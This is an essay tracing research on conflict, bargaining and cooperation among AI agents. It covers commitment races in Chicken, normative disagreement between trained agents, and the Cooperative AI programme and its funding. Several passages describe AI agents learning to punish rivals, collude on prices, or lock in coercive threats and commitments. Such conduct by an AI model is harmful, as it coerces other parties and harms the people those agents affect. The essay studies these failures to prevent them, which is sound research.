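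The agents sometimes treated a fair-minded move as cheating and punished it, as Clifton's agenda had warned. In the concert game, however, one agent went to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, and both got nothing. The tit-for-tat method did not classify this as cheating, so it had no way to respond.

LOLA agents had no explicit concept of fairness, but separate training runs in the concert game settled on different concerts. A developer can therefore end up with an agent that follows a convention the developer did not choose. The two laboratories whose agents had learned to go first in Chicken were in a similar position.

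The experiment does not show how often independently trained agents would clash, because the researchers selected which agents to keep. In the concert game, they discarded agents that were meant to maximise the total but had learned the more equal outcome. They also discarded Coin Game runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. These choices make sense in a test of whether competent agents with different standards can fail. The evidence from LOLA in the altered Coin Game was also weak. Nearly all of those agents leaned towards equality, so the ones the researchers labelled as differing were not very different, and the label made little difference to their scores.

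The proposed remedy was to make agents *norm-adaptive*, able to follow more than one standard. Each agent starts with one welfare function from a list it considers acceptable. If the other agent seems to be following a different standard on that list, the first agent picks again from the list. It punishes only if the other's behaviour fits none of the standards. In the pairing that scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 if only the second agent was flexible and to 0.91 if only the first was. In the concert game, coordination failed only if the two lists had nothing in common.

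A flexible agent is easy to exploit, though. Suppose each developer in the asymmetric concert game chooses between an agent that accepts either concert and one that insists on its favourite. Two flexible agents that pick at random average 3 and 1.5. If only the first insists, they get 4 and 1, and if only the second insists, they get 2 and 2. If both insist, they get nothing. These payoffs ignore the rounds the agents need to find a match. Each developer does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, so this is another game of Chicken, in which committing first is an advantage.

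Better algorithms would not remove this trade-off, as Stastny and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose the first developer's agent supports Bach and nobody can exploit it, so the second agent can get at most 1, by going along. Suppose the second developer's agent supports Stravinsky in the same way, so the first can get at most 2. When the two agents meet, they can then get at most 2 and 1, although a coin toss would have given them 3 and 1.5. This holds even if they can talk to each other. An agent that does better against opponents with other standards must be exploitable.

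Stastny and colleagues simplified the problem in some respects. Each agent knew the other's rewards, whereas real negotiators have reason to hide theirs. The researchers also wrote the list of acceptable standards and the rule for switching between them. Flexible agents could still disagree about how to settle a disagreement, for instance if each gave most weight to the standard it preferred.

In 2021, researchers at DeepMind also released Melting Pot, a suite of test scenarios that *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes as a way to measure how well agents generalise to new social partners. Such a test can identify agents that get along only with copies of themselves, which self-play would not reveal. Running learning algorithms in Melting Pot and other older environments took a great deal of computing power, so Guo and colleagues built faster ones.

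### What the learning agents lacked

The agents of this period had almost no general knowledge. An agent in Gathering knew nothing about apples or rivals except what had affected its rewards. A person who has never been in a price war can work out beforehand why to avoid one, but Calvano's algorithms had to learn by trying prices repeatedly. Leibo and colleagues said that their agents could represent only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", not by conscious deliberation. This seriously limits their use for studying commitment races, since Kokotajlo imagined systems that think about other agents' commitments before meeting them.

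The agents' language was just as limited. Lewis's agents could discuss how to divide books, hats and balls, and 76 per cent of the imitator's messages in self-play were already in its training data. These agents couldn't propose a different kind of deal or explain why an offer was unfair. Clifton and Riché's agents could announce only that they were punishing, and the agents in the concert game couldn't suggest tossing a coin.

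Experimenters also supplied every reason the agents had to threaten or commit. The agents in Gathering fired because the researchers had given them a beam and designed the game so that firing it increased their reward. Tit-for-tat agents punished because their designers had written a rule for it. Calvano's algorithms come closest to an exception, since they learned to punish by themselves. But they could only set prices, and the researchers had chosen a game in which doing so could hurt a rival. No agent had a broader goal that might lead it to discover that extortion was useful.

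No agent chose to make itself unable to back down, either. When two agents met in cross-play, each followed habits it had formed before the encounter, much like the systems in Kokotajlo's story. But the researchers had fixed those habits by ending the training. Such an experiment can show what happens when agents with incompatible commitments meet, but not whether an agent would rush to commit itself.

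Claim 1 was therefore still true in 2021 in the sense that no system had the three capacities in full. LOLA agents could read one another's parameters and predict a learning step. Other agents changed as they learned, but only by a method that people had chosen, and none could bind itself. But the claim was already wrong in 2017 as a reason to think that nobody could run useful experiments. Stastny's agents could fail without any of the three capacities, because they trained separately, had different ideas of fairness and had no way to settle the difference.

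The evidence on claim 2 is more mixed. Increasing network size had opposite effects in two games with similar payoffs, and a bargaining style that worked on a simulated partner drove people away. Results like these would be a poor guide to how aggressive an advanced system would be. The trade-off between flexibility and exploitation is more likely to hold for advanced systems, because it follows from the payoffs and the definition of an equilibrium, regardless of the kind of agent playing. Stastny's experiments also showed that trained neural networks do end up with incompatible conventions.

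A critic could reply that more capable agents would notice the disagreement and talk it through. Stastny and colleagues hoped for something similar and suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use. But agents that could talk might also argue more persuasively for the standard that suited them. To find out which would happen, researchers needed agents that could hold such a conversation.

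## How academic researchers received the work

Universities and machine-learning conferences took up conflict among AI systems mostly under the name Cooperative AI. Dafoe and colleagues argued for that name in their survey of December 2020, eleven months after Clifton's agenda. Both documents discuss commitment, punishment and private information, and use the same political science to explain why rational parties fail to settle. Clifton started from wars and threats, while Dafoe and colleagues started from the gains that people and machines miss when they fail to work together.

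### What the new field was for

Dafoe and colleagues defined Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, whether people or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They feared that without a precise definition, the term would come to mean much the same as trustworthy or beneficial AI. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem between a person and a machine that ought to serve that person, while Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems among several parties whose preferences all count. If a hospital and an insurer each use an AI negotiator, alignment researchers would ask whether each negotiator is loyal to its employer, and Cooperative AI researchers would ask whether the two can reach a deal.

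Dafoe and colleagues' reasons for starting in 2020 had little to do with transformative AI. Researchers had long known that systems open to many different agents need agents that can learn, and learning methods had recently improved greatly. Two-player contests such as chess had been a sensible place to begin because they are mathematically tractable, but the group argued that games of pure conflict are unusual. If two players have two options each and only their rankings of the outcomes matter, there are 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority the players share some interest. Some researchers had already moved on to Hanabi, a card game in which the players all win or lose together, or to Diplomacy, a board game about alliances.

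Dafoe and colleagues also wanted training tasks in which cooperation was crucial to success, nontrivial, learnable and measurable. Small games could meet those conditions in 2020, so anyone who accepted this programme could start work without waiting for systems that could threaten a government. Claim 1, that no existing system had the capacities that worried Clifton, was therefore no obstacle.

The survey divides the subject into four capabilities and uses a small game to show why each matters. The first is *understanding*. Suppose one researcher will work on problem A whatever happens, and his colleague would be equally happy with A or B as long as they work together. Working together is worth 1 to her, working alone on A is worth −0.1, and working alone on B is worth 0. She should choose A only if she thinks he is more than about 52 per cent likely to choose it. If she doesn't know his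 preferences, she may choose B, and then she gets 0 and he gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.

The second is *communication*. Suppose two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes two people to catch, or a hare. Each gets 1 if both choose the stag, but a hunter who chooses it alone loses 1.2, and the hare is worth 0. Even if both know all this, each should choose the hare unless the other is more than about 55 per cent likely to choose the stag. Talking solves the problem, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by choosing the stag.

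Talk may not help in Chicken, because a driver may pretend not to hear. The third capability, *commitment*, can work where talk fails, for example when one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel. The last capability is *institutions*, such as courts and customs, which can change a game's payoffs or help players settle on one equilibrium.

The game of Chicken shows how the survey and the earlier work differ in emphasis. Kokotajlo saw the ability to commit as the danger, since both drivers might commit at once. Dafoe and colleagues saw it mainly as a way to avoid a crash. They touched on Kokotajlo's worry only in passing, when they noted that players who commit in turn are less likely to miscoordinate.

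### How much space threats received

About three of the survey's 33 pages cover the possible harms of cooperative skill, and less than one page is about coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues defined as trying to get something through threats or force. They saw the problem clearly, though. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, one that has learned to gain their trust can deceive them, and one that can make credible promises can make credible threats. They added that cooperation often depends on coercion, as when a contract includes penalties for breaking it. Sellers who cooperate to fix prices also harm their customers.

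They nevertheless proposed, as a baseline, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make the world better off. They argued that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic ones. They also argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as the balance between two chess players changes little if both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up.

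The commitment race in Chicken gives reason to doubt this. If there is a one in twenty chance that both drivers lock their wheels before either notices, each still does best to race, but expects a payoff of −0.5, compared with −0.1 when neither could commit. Both are worse off, though still equally matched. Dafoe and colleagues conceded that their argument applied best to coercion that merely transfers wealth. For destructive threats they relied on deterrence, and pointed out that the world has not become more destructive since nuclear weapons were invented. But deterrence works only if each side sees the other's commitment in time, and a commitment race is dangerous because they may not.

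In their survey, Dafoe and colleagues also asked whether researchers could build test environments to evaluate "the coercive disposition of AI agents", so they probably thought threats could be studied by experiment. They also asked whether commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, favour cooperation over coercion more than commitments one party makes alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* later called, similarly, for faster progress on cooperative commitments than on other kinds, because two AI systems might each lock their successors into demanding 60 per cent of the same resource before either could check what the other had done.

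### A comment in *Nature* and two workshops

The survey was written for a workshop on Cooperative AI that four of the survey's eight authors had already helped to organise. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted the workshop on 12 December 2020. NeurIPS's *Workshop* (2020) lists nine organisers, including Conitzer and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The call for papers, in NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI*, invited work on commitment problems and on agents that negotiate and bargain.

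Fearon, whose theory of war Clifton had used, gave one of the five keynote talks, titled "Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges: Game Play and Game Design". The title matches a conjecture Dafoe and colleagues attribute to him, that designing institutions is a harder and more important problem than playing the game well. Another speaker, Sarit Kraus, had argued in 1997 that researchers should study agents with partly conflicting interests. Academic computer scientists had been building negotiating agents since the 1990s, so experimenting on machine bargaining was not new to this audience.

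The programme in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *NeurIPS 2020* (2020) lists 24 papers, on subjects such as bridge bidding, voting rules, helping a partner in Atari games and playing Diplomacy without messages. No title mentions threats, extortion or commitment, although a title is only a rough guide to its paper's contents. The workshop is also weak evidence of how outsiders judged the survey, because at least seven of the survey's eight authors were among the workshop's 49 reviewers.

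In May 2021, Dafoe and five others took the case to a wider audience in a four-page *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. In its opening, reproduced in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they complained that AI research had long been "steeped in a kind of methodological individualism". For example, self-driving cars were getting good at handling the physical world but could not yet coordinate well with other drivers. They asked for more work on cooperative games, norms and tools that help people cooperate, according to the University of Waterloo, where one of them, Kate Larson, is a professor.

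Rohin Shah, who had been lukewarm about Clifton's agenda, reviewed the comment in his newsletter. He agreed that its goals would make the world better in expectation, and expected agents with better cooperative skills to be less likely to fall into bargaining failures and commitment races. He was less sure about the method it promoted, multi-agent reinforcement learning, and suggested that it might be better to train a large language model and then use people's judgments to make it cooperative. Shah worked at DeepMind, as did some of the people whose work he was reviewing, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

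His warmer response doesn't show that the framing won him over, because the goal he liked best of those he listed, AI that helps others cooperate, for example by translating between languages, was largely absent from Clifton's agenda. But the "cooperative AI" label was spreading. In the same issue, Shah summarised recent work at the Center on Long-Term Risk and described its general theme as cooperative AI, with a focus on averting s-risks. In one of the proposals, *collaborative game specification*, agents talk before they bargain, to agree on a model of the game they are playing. Each agent has reason to lie about its model to get a better deal, so an agent should refuse to go on if the other's model is too different from its own.

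The second workshop took place in December 2021. Its five organisers included Edward Hughes, the only one who had co-written the survey, and Foerster, who had helped to invent LOLA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) describes two themes: how to give agents reasons to cooperate when their interests partly conflict, and how to coordinate once everyone wants to, including with unfamiliar partners. The workshop accepted 35 papers, including two with "bargaining" in their titles and the study of normative disagreement by Stastny, Clifton, Dafoe and others.

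That study concerned agents that fail to cooperate because their ideas of fairness differ. This part of the conflict agenda fitted into the workshops most easily, and researchers could measure the failure in small games. None of the other titles mentions threats or commitments either. Neither workshop's site gives reasons for accepting or rejecting papers, so it is unclear whether reviewers turned down work on extortion or nobody submitted any. Both workshops also made it easy to take part, since papers could be up to eight pages long and authors could publish the same work elsewhere later.

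### A theory paper with no experiments

Work that began with threats reached a more demanding venue in May 2021, when Oesterheld and Conitzer presented *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* at AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems. They introduced their theory with an imaginary dispute between two countries over a desert on their border, and their results were examples and proofs. They proved that, under certain assumptions about how the representatives play, finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly.

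A longer version by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in October 2022. The reviewers' reasons for accepting the work are unknown, but the two acceptances count against a strong form of claim 4, that talent and money should go elsewhere until suitable systems exist. At least some academic reviewers accepted a theory of how machines might avoid costly conflict without requiring an advanced AI system or any experiment.

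### "Foundations of Cooperative AI"

The fullest academic defence of starting with theory came after ChatGPT but drew almost entirely on earlier work. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) acknowledged that researchers could also study how people cooperate or run experiments, but argued that game theory was the most natural foundation because it supplies the basic language for situations in which several agents pursue their own goals. They also thought game theory needed new foundations of its own, since AI agents might face copies of themselves, read one another's code or be unsure whether they are in a simulation.

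Their first example shows what theory can do by itself. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two, and its users care only about that quality. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives the users nothing and each agent 2.

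Each agent's payoff is always within 4 points of the users' payoff. With more quality levels, the agents could be as close to perfectly aligned as one liked, relative to what is at stake, and still end up at 0. This is a good reply to the view that aligning each system separately is enough, and nobody needs an experiment to see that it is possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld also said that typical learning algorithms would end up at 0, a prediction researchers can check with existing programs.

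In repeated games, cooperation can be an equilibrium that learning algorithms may still fail to reach. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets nothing. Each cooperates until the other defects, and defects for ever afterwards. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting now is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation can therefore last if γ is at least one third. But mutual defection and many other outcomes are also equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs that read each other's code.

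This is a fair test of claim 3, that nobody can correct a theory that nobody can test. Theory established that cooperation was possible, and experiments showed that ordinary learners tend not to reach it. Conitzer and Oesterheld treated that as a problem to solve, and called equilibrium selection important and understudied. So a researcher can start from theory and still use experiments to correct it. However, the experiments used simple learners, so a critic who accepts claim 2, that results from simpler systems would not carry over, could discount them.

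Experiments can't settle some of their questions. Suppose an AI agent knows that its opponent simulates it once before half of their encounters, so it faces the same decision twice in those encounters and once in the others. When the agent is about to act, how likely is it that this encounter involves no simulation? Some philosophers would say one half, because half of the encounters involve no simulation. Others would say one third, because only one in three of the moments at which the agent decides occurs in such an encounter. Watching agents would show which answer they use, but not which they should use. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, roughly speaking, agents can make good decisions with either answer if they combine it with the right theory of choice.

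The answer can affect whether agents cooperate. In their example, the first player can send the second 10 dollars, which triples on the way, and the second can send some back. Suppose the first player sometimes simulates the second and sends the money only if the simulated copy returns 15 dollars, and the rest of the time sends it without checking. A second player that always keeps everything gets 30 dollars when it isn't checked and nothing when it is, while one that always returns 15 dollars gets 15 in both cases. Returning 15 dollars therefore earns the second player more on average if the first player checks more than half the time. A designer can work this out in advance, but an agent in the middle of the game has to consider whether it might be the copy.

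Claim 3 therefore does less damage to this part of the theory, which is partly about how to design agents, because argument alone can expose a bad design. But Conitzer and Oesterheld admitted that work on program games doesn't address how an agent should learn or reason, because it assumes that the people who submit the programs are rational. They hoped for a system that would learn to find the cooperative programs on its own. Whether anyone can build one is an empirical question.

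### Why cooperation was easier to accept than conflict

Research on cooperation may have been received more warmly because researchers could already test it in games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. Work on extortion between advanced AI systems had no comparable test environments. Machine learning conference reviewers like measurable results, and the survey called for tasks that would provide them.

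But researchers also had environments for studying conflict, such as Gathering and the Coin Game, and Leibo, who helped create Gathering, co-wrote the survey. Researchers lacked environments in which an agent could come up with a threat on its own or choose to commit itself in advance. The first explanation therefore accounts better for the absence of commitment races from the workshops than for the preference for the word "cooperation".

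The other explanation is that cooperation was a more appealing way to describe the subject. Dafoe and colleagues openly said that they had considered labels such as "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction", and rejected them because they did not convey the social purpose of the research. Researchers on AI conflict came to use the label "Cooperative AI" themselves. Clifton and two co-authors listed it among the keywords of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which they presented at AAMAS in 2025. Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on the same subject four years earlier had keywords including delegation and smart contracts, but not Cooperative AI.

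The framing explanation seems to me the better supported of the two, but neither can be separated from who wrote the papers. Dafoe and colleagues wrote from DeepMind, Oxford and Waterloo, and had the support of a conference workshop and a *Nature* comment. Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small group with an unusual concern about extreme suffering. A survey on threats might have been received just as well if it came from DeepMind, and an agenda on cooperation might have been received no better if it came from Clifton's group. Conitzer and Oesterheld also cited Clifton's agenda, but only to compare it with the survey by Dafoe and colleagues and the *Nature* comment.

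## What the funding record shows

Claim 4 was that money and talent should go elsewhere or wait. Budgets, grant lists and yearly plans show who paid for research on AI conflict and when, but seldom why, because funders rarely explained in public what they had turned down.

### The Center's budget and its grants

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, planned to spend $1.83 million in 2021 and to employ the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff. In October 2020 it had $950,000 in reserve, enough for about six and a half months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. It asked donors for another $550,000 to cover a full year. A new Swiss non-profit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), had promised to pay roughly its "fair share" of the costs, but not all of them.

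Some other AI safety groups spent more, and others less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, best known for mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, spent $7.5 million in 2020. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group that works much more with machine learning, spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept its spending below plan. If donors had mainly wanted experiments, the university group would probably have had more money than the institute. The comparison is rough because the institute's spending also covered engineers, most of whom left after it wound down a large undisclosed project, and because universities often cover costs that an independent group has to pay itself.

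The Center on Long-Term Risk's spending grew quickly. It budgeted 236,000 Swiss francs a month for 2022, or about $3.1 million a year, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. By then it relied heavily on CERR and warned that it might struggle to keep operating at that level without CERR's support.

The Center also ran a small fund for outside researchers. By the end of 2021 the fund had chosen 20 recipients, who received about $1.16 million in total, including later renewals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* gives the date, the amount and the managers' reasons for each. About three-quarters of the money went to the nine recipients below, for work related to cooperation, conflict or the theory behind them. Much of the rest supported animal welfare work, general studies and careers.

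| Recipient | First paid | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2018 | $27,450 | A year without teaching, to study whether AI systems that can't affect one another should still take account of one another's choices |
| Arif Ahmed | October 2019 | $81,503 | A year without teaching, to work on decision theory |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three others | December 2019 | $20,000 | Simulations of races to build powerful technologies |
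| Johannes Treutlein | June 2020 | $144,579 | A master's degree focused on multi-agent reinforcement learning |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | August 2020 | $83,343 | Research time during a doctorate, on multi-agent reinforcement learning |
| Nisan Stiennon | May 2021 | $81,000 | Theorems about what it means for agents to cooperate |
| Samuel Martin | July 2021 | $78,165 | Connecting multi-agent safety research to scenarios of catastrophe |
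| Caspar Oesterheld | August 2021 | $100,000 | Doctoral research in computer science |
| University of Michigan | October 2021 | $251,060 | Methods for designing and evaluating bargaining agents |

Treutlein, DiGiovanni and the Michigan group, who worked on learning or bargaining agents, received about $479,000. Kokotajlo, Ahmed, Stiennon and Oesterheld, who worked mainly on theory, received about $290,000. The fund's managers knew that funding theory was risky. They were unsure whether Ahmed's work would ever apply to AI safety, but they thought he was exceptionally well suited to it and that little academic work had been done on the subject.

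### The turn toward learning agents

In its plans for 2021, the Center said it would build a field around "bargaining in artificial learners", using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It had hired a research engineer, Maxime Riché, and was assembling a repository of algorithms, game environments and other software to make experiments easy to run. It thought the environments that other researchers used did not capture the cooperation problems it cared about. It was also considering spinning off a machine-learning laboratory for multi-agent safety, which might attract people who would not apply to the Center.

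Although this looks like an answer to the objection, the Center did not mention outside criticism when explaining it. During 2020 it had come to think that AI developers could make bargaining failures less likely by coordinating on certain features of their systems, such as how the systems form beliefs about one another and which equilibrium they aim for. It thought experiments with learning agents could make more people aware of the technical obstacles and produce candidate solutions. The Center also wanted to publish examples of the research it valued before offering larger grants for it.

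Clifton's agenda had also proposed experiments with learning agents before the Center announced its plans for 2021. Treutlein based his studies on that part of the agenda and received his first grant in June 2020, six months before the announcement.

The Center was not giving up on theory either. In the same document it described talks with several universities about founding an academic institute, perhaps on decision theory and AI. It thought a university would bring prestige but somewhat less freedom. The Center would have been unlikely to seek prestige through decision theory if it had accepted claim 3, that nobody can correct a theory that nobody can test.

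Outsiders may still have influenced the Center in ways that were not recorded. In the second half of 2020 its staff gave talks at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and five other organisations, and someone in those audiences could easily have asked about the lack of experiments. But the Center had no regular way of collecting such criticism. It planned to ask outside experts to assess its research in 2021, but a year later it admitted that it had lacked the capacity.

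The Center did cite an outside argument for experiments in its account of 2022, when it began testing language models. It wrote that there were strong arguments for people who hope to influence advanced AI to invest in experiments on existing systems, and pointed to Ajeya Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra's argument was about AI safety in general, and it supports experiments without implying that the earlier theory was worthless. So even here the Center was taking up an opportunity rather than conceding the objection.

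The largest grant, to Michigan, shows how uncertain the fund's managers were about the new direction. It supported two years of work led by Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who develops *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, in which researchers have programs play one another in simulation, use the results to estimate the payoffs of a game too complicated to write down, and then look for its equilibria. The managers hoped the project would draw machine-learning researchers' attention to bargaining problems and give them training environments. They disagreed about the work's ultimate merit, but decided it was worth the risk because Wellman was accomplished and shared their concerns. They did not explain the disagreement.

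The experiments brought some academic recognition, notably for the study of normative disagreement by Stastny and colleagues. But the Center did not quickly learn from them what to do. At the end of 2021, it still described its best ideas for reducing s-risks as either indirect, such as doing more research, or too uncertain to carry out yet.

### Fifteen million dollars for cooperation

CERR made by far the largest commitment of the period. In May 2021, on the day that Dafoe and five others published their comment in *Nature*, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that CERR had pledged $15 million to establish it. The pledge was more than eight times the Center's annual budget and came about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The foundation's purpose was to support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI.

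The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe founded, credits the 2020 survey by Dafoe and colleagues with the foundation's creation. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that CERR made the commitment partly on the recommendation of the Center's staff, three of whom then helped set up the foundation. Both accounts can be true, since the survey gave the donor a respectable academic programme to support and the Center's staff were in a position to recommend it.

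The same people were on several sides of these decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's prospective trustees, named in 2021, were Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly, who also chaired the Center's board. CERR (since renamed Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*) also put money into Amodei's company, Anthropic, partly on the Center's advice. CERR's support for the field is therefore weak evidence of what a neutral funder would have thought of the objection.

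The projects that CERR and the foundation chose to fund are more informative. The first major grant, announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Conitzer. CERR added $3 million. The laboratory aimed to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, so most of its work would be theoretical. The foundation also granted $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt in Foerster's new laboratory at Oxford. Schroeder de Witt works mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning.

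Theory thus got more than 17 times as much as experiments with learning agents in this first round. The ratio exaggerates the donors' preference, since one grant set up a laboratory and the other supported one researcher. Still, the donors had the option of funding experiments led by one of the inventors of LOLA, and they put most of the money into foundational research. They evidently didn't think theoretical research had to wait for suitable systems.

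### What other funders gave as reasons

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky set priorities, supported the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center's *Transparency* lists it as an institutional donor alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Community Foundation for Ireland, without giving amounts. Open Philanthropy's best-documented involvement concerned how people should talk about the far future.

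In 2019 the Center worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on two sets of communication guidelines. Beckstead's guidelines encouraged the wider community of people concerned with the long-term future to highlight beliefs and priorities that matter to those who focus on s-risks. The Center's guidelines, written for its own side, recommended nuance about pessimistic views of the future, more emphasis on moral cooperation and uncertainty, and care to anticipate misunderstandings. The Center had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, but it postponed this and, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022.

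This is evidence that ethics affected the Center's relations with a major funder. The guidelines cover how to discuss a disagreement about values, and they would have been just as necessary if the Center had run many experiments. They don't show that Open Philanthropy gave less because of the disagreement. The Center also left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could do harm, so outside donors had less to judge it by, whatever they thought of its methods.

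The clearest statement about funding came from Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce global catastrophic risks. A reader of the Center's plans had asked whether the fund supported the Center and, if not, why. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, a public question session held in December 2020, Habryka explained why the fund was wary of large organisations in general. He thought the fund lacked the capacity to judge a new organisation's work well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. Supporting three organisations at $500,000 each would also have taken up almost the whole budget.

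The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund spent $1.4 million in all of 2020, less than the Center planned to spend on itself in 2021. Habryka was more comfortable with established organisations if other evaluators were already examining them and could be consulted. This was a general remark, but it applies to the Center, which by its own account had no systematic outside evaluation of its research. A physics institute of the same size, also without such evaluation, would have had the same trouble.

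Size can't be the whole explanation for long, because the fund expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. Another manager was more hopeful than Habryka that it could grow to support larger organisations, for example by splitting its managers into two teams. But in 2020 the obstacle was real, and it was unrelated to whether anyone could test a theory of bargaining.

A similar objection affected one recorded decision by the Center's own fund. Tidmarsh and three colleagues had asked for $75,000 to extend *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of competition to build AI, by simulating many interacting actors. The fund's managers consulted advisers inside and outside the Center. One adviser was tentatively sceptical that such simulations could be usefully applied to AI races "at this point" and urged the team to make sure its work connected with real-world problems.

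The fund gave $20,000. The adviser's doubt resembles claim 2, that results from simpler systems would not carry over, but it was only one of several reasons for the cut. Another reviewer thought the team needed more research experience, and the managers felt the team hadn't used criticism well. Some managers also suspected they were being too pessimistic. The objection can therefore account for at most $55,000, and probably for much less.

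Doubts about the likelihood of AI conflict, such as Shah's, are even harder to find in the funding record, because donors who shared them could have given to other causes without documenting why. Ethical doubts are a little easier to find. One donor who compared AI safety charities every year called the Center's focus on suffering misguided, though he granted that it approached the subject thoughtfully. He continued to describe its game theory without objecting to the lack of experiments, even though he had criticized the quality or relevance of other groups' work.

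Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was blunter in a testimonial for the Center's fundraising in late 2022. He was glad that somebody was doing the job and thought the Center occasionally made progress, but he also thought it spent effort on obvious dead ends, which he did not name. He was probably not objecting to theory as such, since his own institute was known for mathematical theory.

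Few reasons were stated, and the ones above come from a small circle. Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy and advised the Long-Term Future Fund. Jonas Vollmer, who left the Center in June 2020, went on to run the organisation that housed the fund. People who know one another this well can settle much in conversation, so the objection may have come up more often in private than in writing. On the written evidence, size is the best-supported reason for a particular funder to hold back, and ethics is the best-supported source of friction. Lack of experiments has much less support than either.

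### After suitable systems arrived

In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, a sudden drop in donations led the Center to cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent. Staff took voluntary pay cuts so that the reserves would last six months. The Center had begun testing language models by then, so if a lack of experiments had been keeping donors away, it should have found it easier to raise money.

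The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund for outside researchers shrank as well. No grant since the start of 2023 has come close to the $251,060 that Michigan received, and the three made between October 2025 and March 2026 were for $1,300, $5,000 and £1,200. The fund kept funding theory alongside experiments. In September 2023 it paid $15,277 to free Nathaniel Sauerberg from teaching so that he could work on safe Pareto improvements, and in July 2024 it paid £9,000 for a project that tested language models for punitive behaviour. By 2026 the Center had two research agendas, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about safe Pareto improvements.

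Larger sums now come from other funders. On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting AI agents (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm is also contributing. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. The larger amount is more than half of what the Center planned to spend in all of 2021. Applications closed on 9 August, and the foundation expected to announce the awards in the autumn.

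The call covers four areas: the behaviour of large populations of agents, including how they fail; the protocols that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitment; ways to monitor agents after release; and realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations. The call does not name threats or extortion as topics, although a researcher could study them under several of these headings.

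Technology companies and a government agency joined in only once there were agents to study. That timing fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that they had been waiting for agents. The foundation gave a different reason for acting now. It said that agents belonging to different owners are starting to meet on shared digital infrastructure, and that market forces won't solve all the resulting problems. A funder can respond to a danger because it has come closer, even if researchers could have studied it just as well five years earlier.

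Both motives may be at work, because the change that made the problem urgent also made it easier to test. The prominence of test environments in the call suggests that testability was a factor. In 2020 the Center was writing its own software because it thought existing environments missed the problems it cared about. Six years later, a fund more than five times the size of the Center's annual budget was offering to pay others to build test environments.

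## What language-model agents made testable

Stastny's agents ended up in conflict because they followed different standards of fairness and had no way to discuss them. A *language model* can discuss them. It is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A researcher can describe a border dispute to it in a paragraph, tell it which country it represents, and ask it to bargain, answer a threat, or write a program that will bargain for it. Calvano's pricing algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a single game. A language model has already learned something about borders, bluffs and broken promises from its training text, so the researcher can change the dispute by changing the paragraph, then run it hundreds of times to see whether the result holds.

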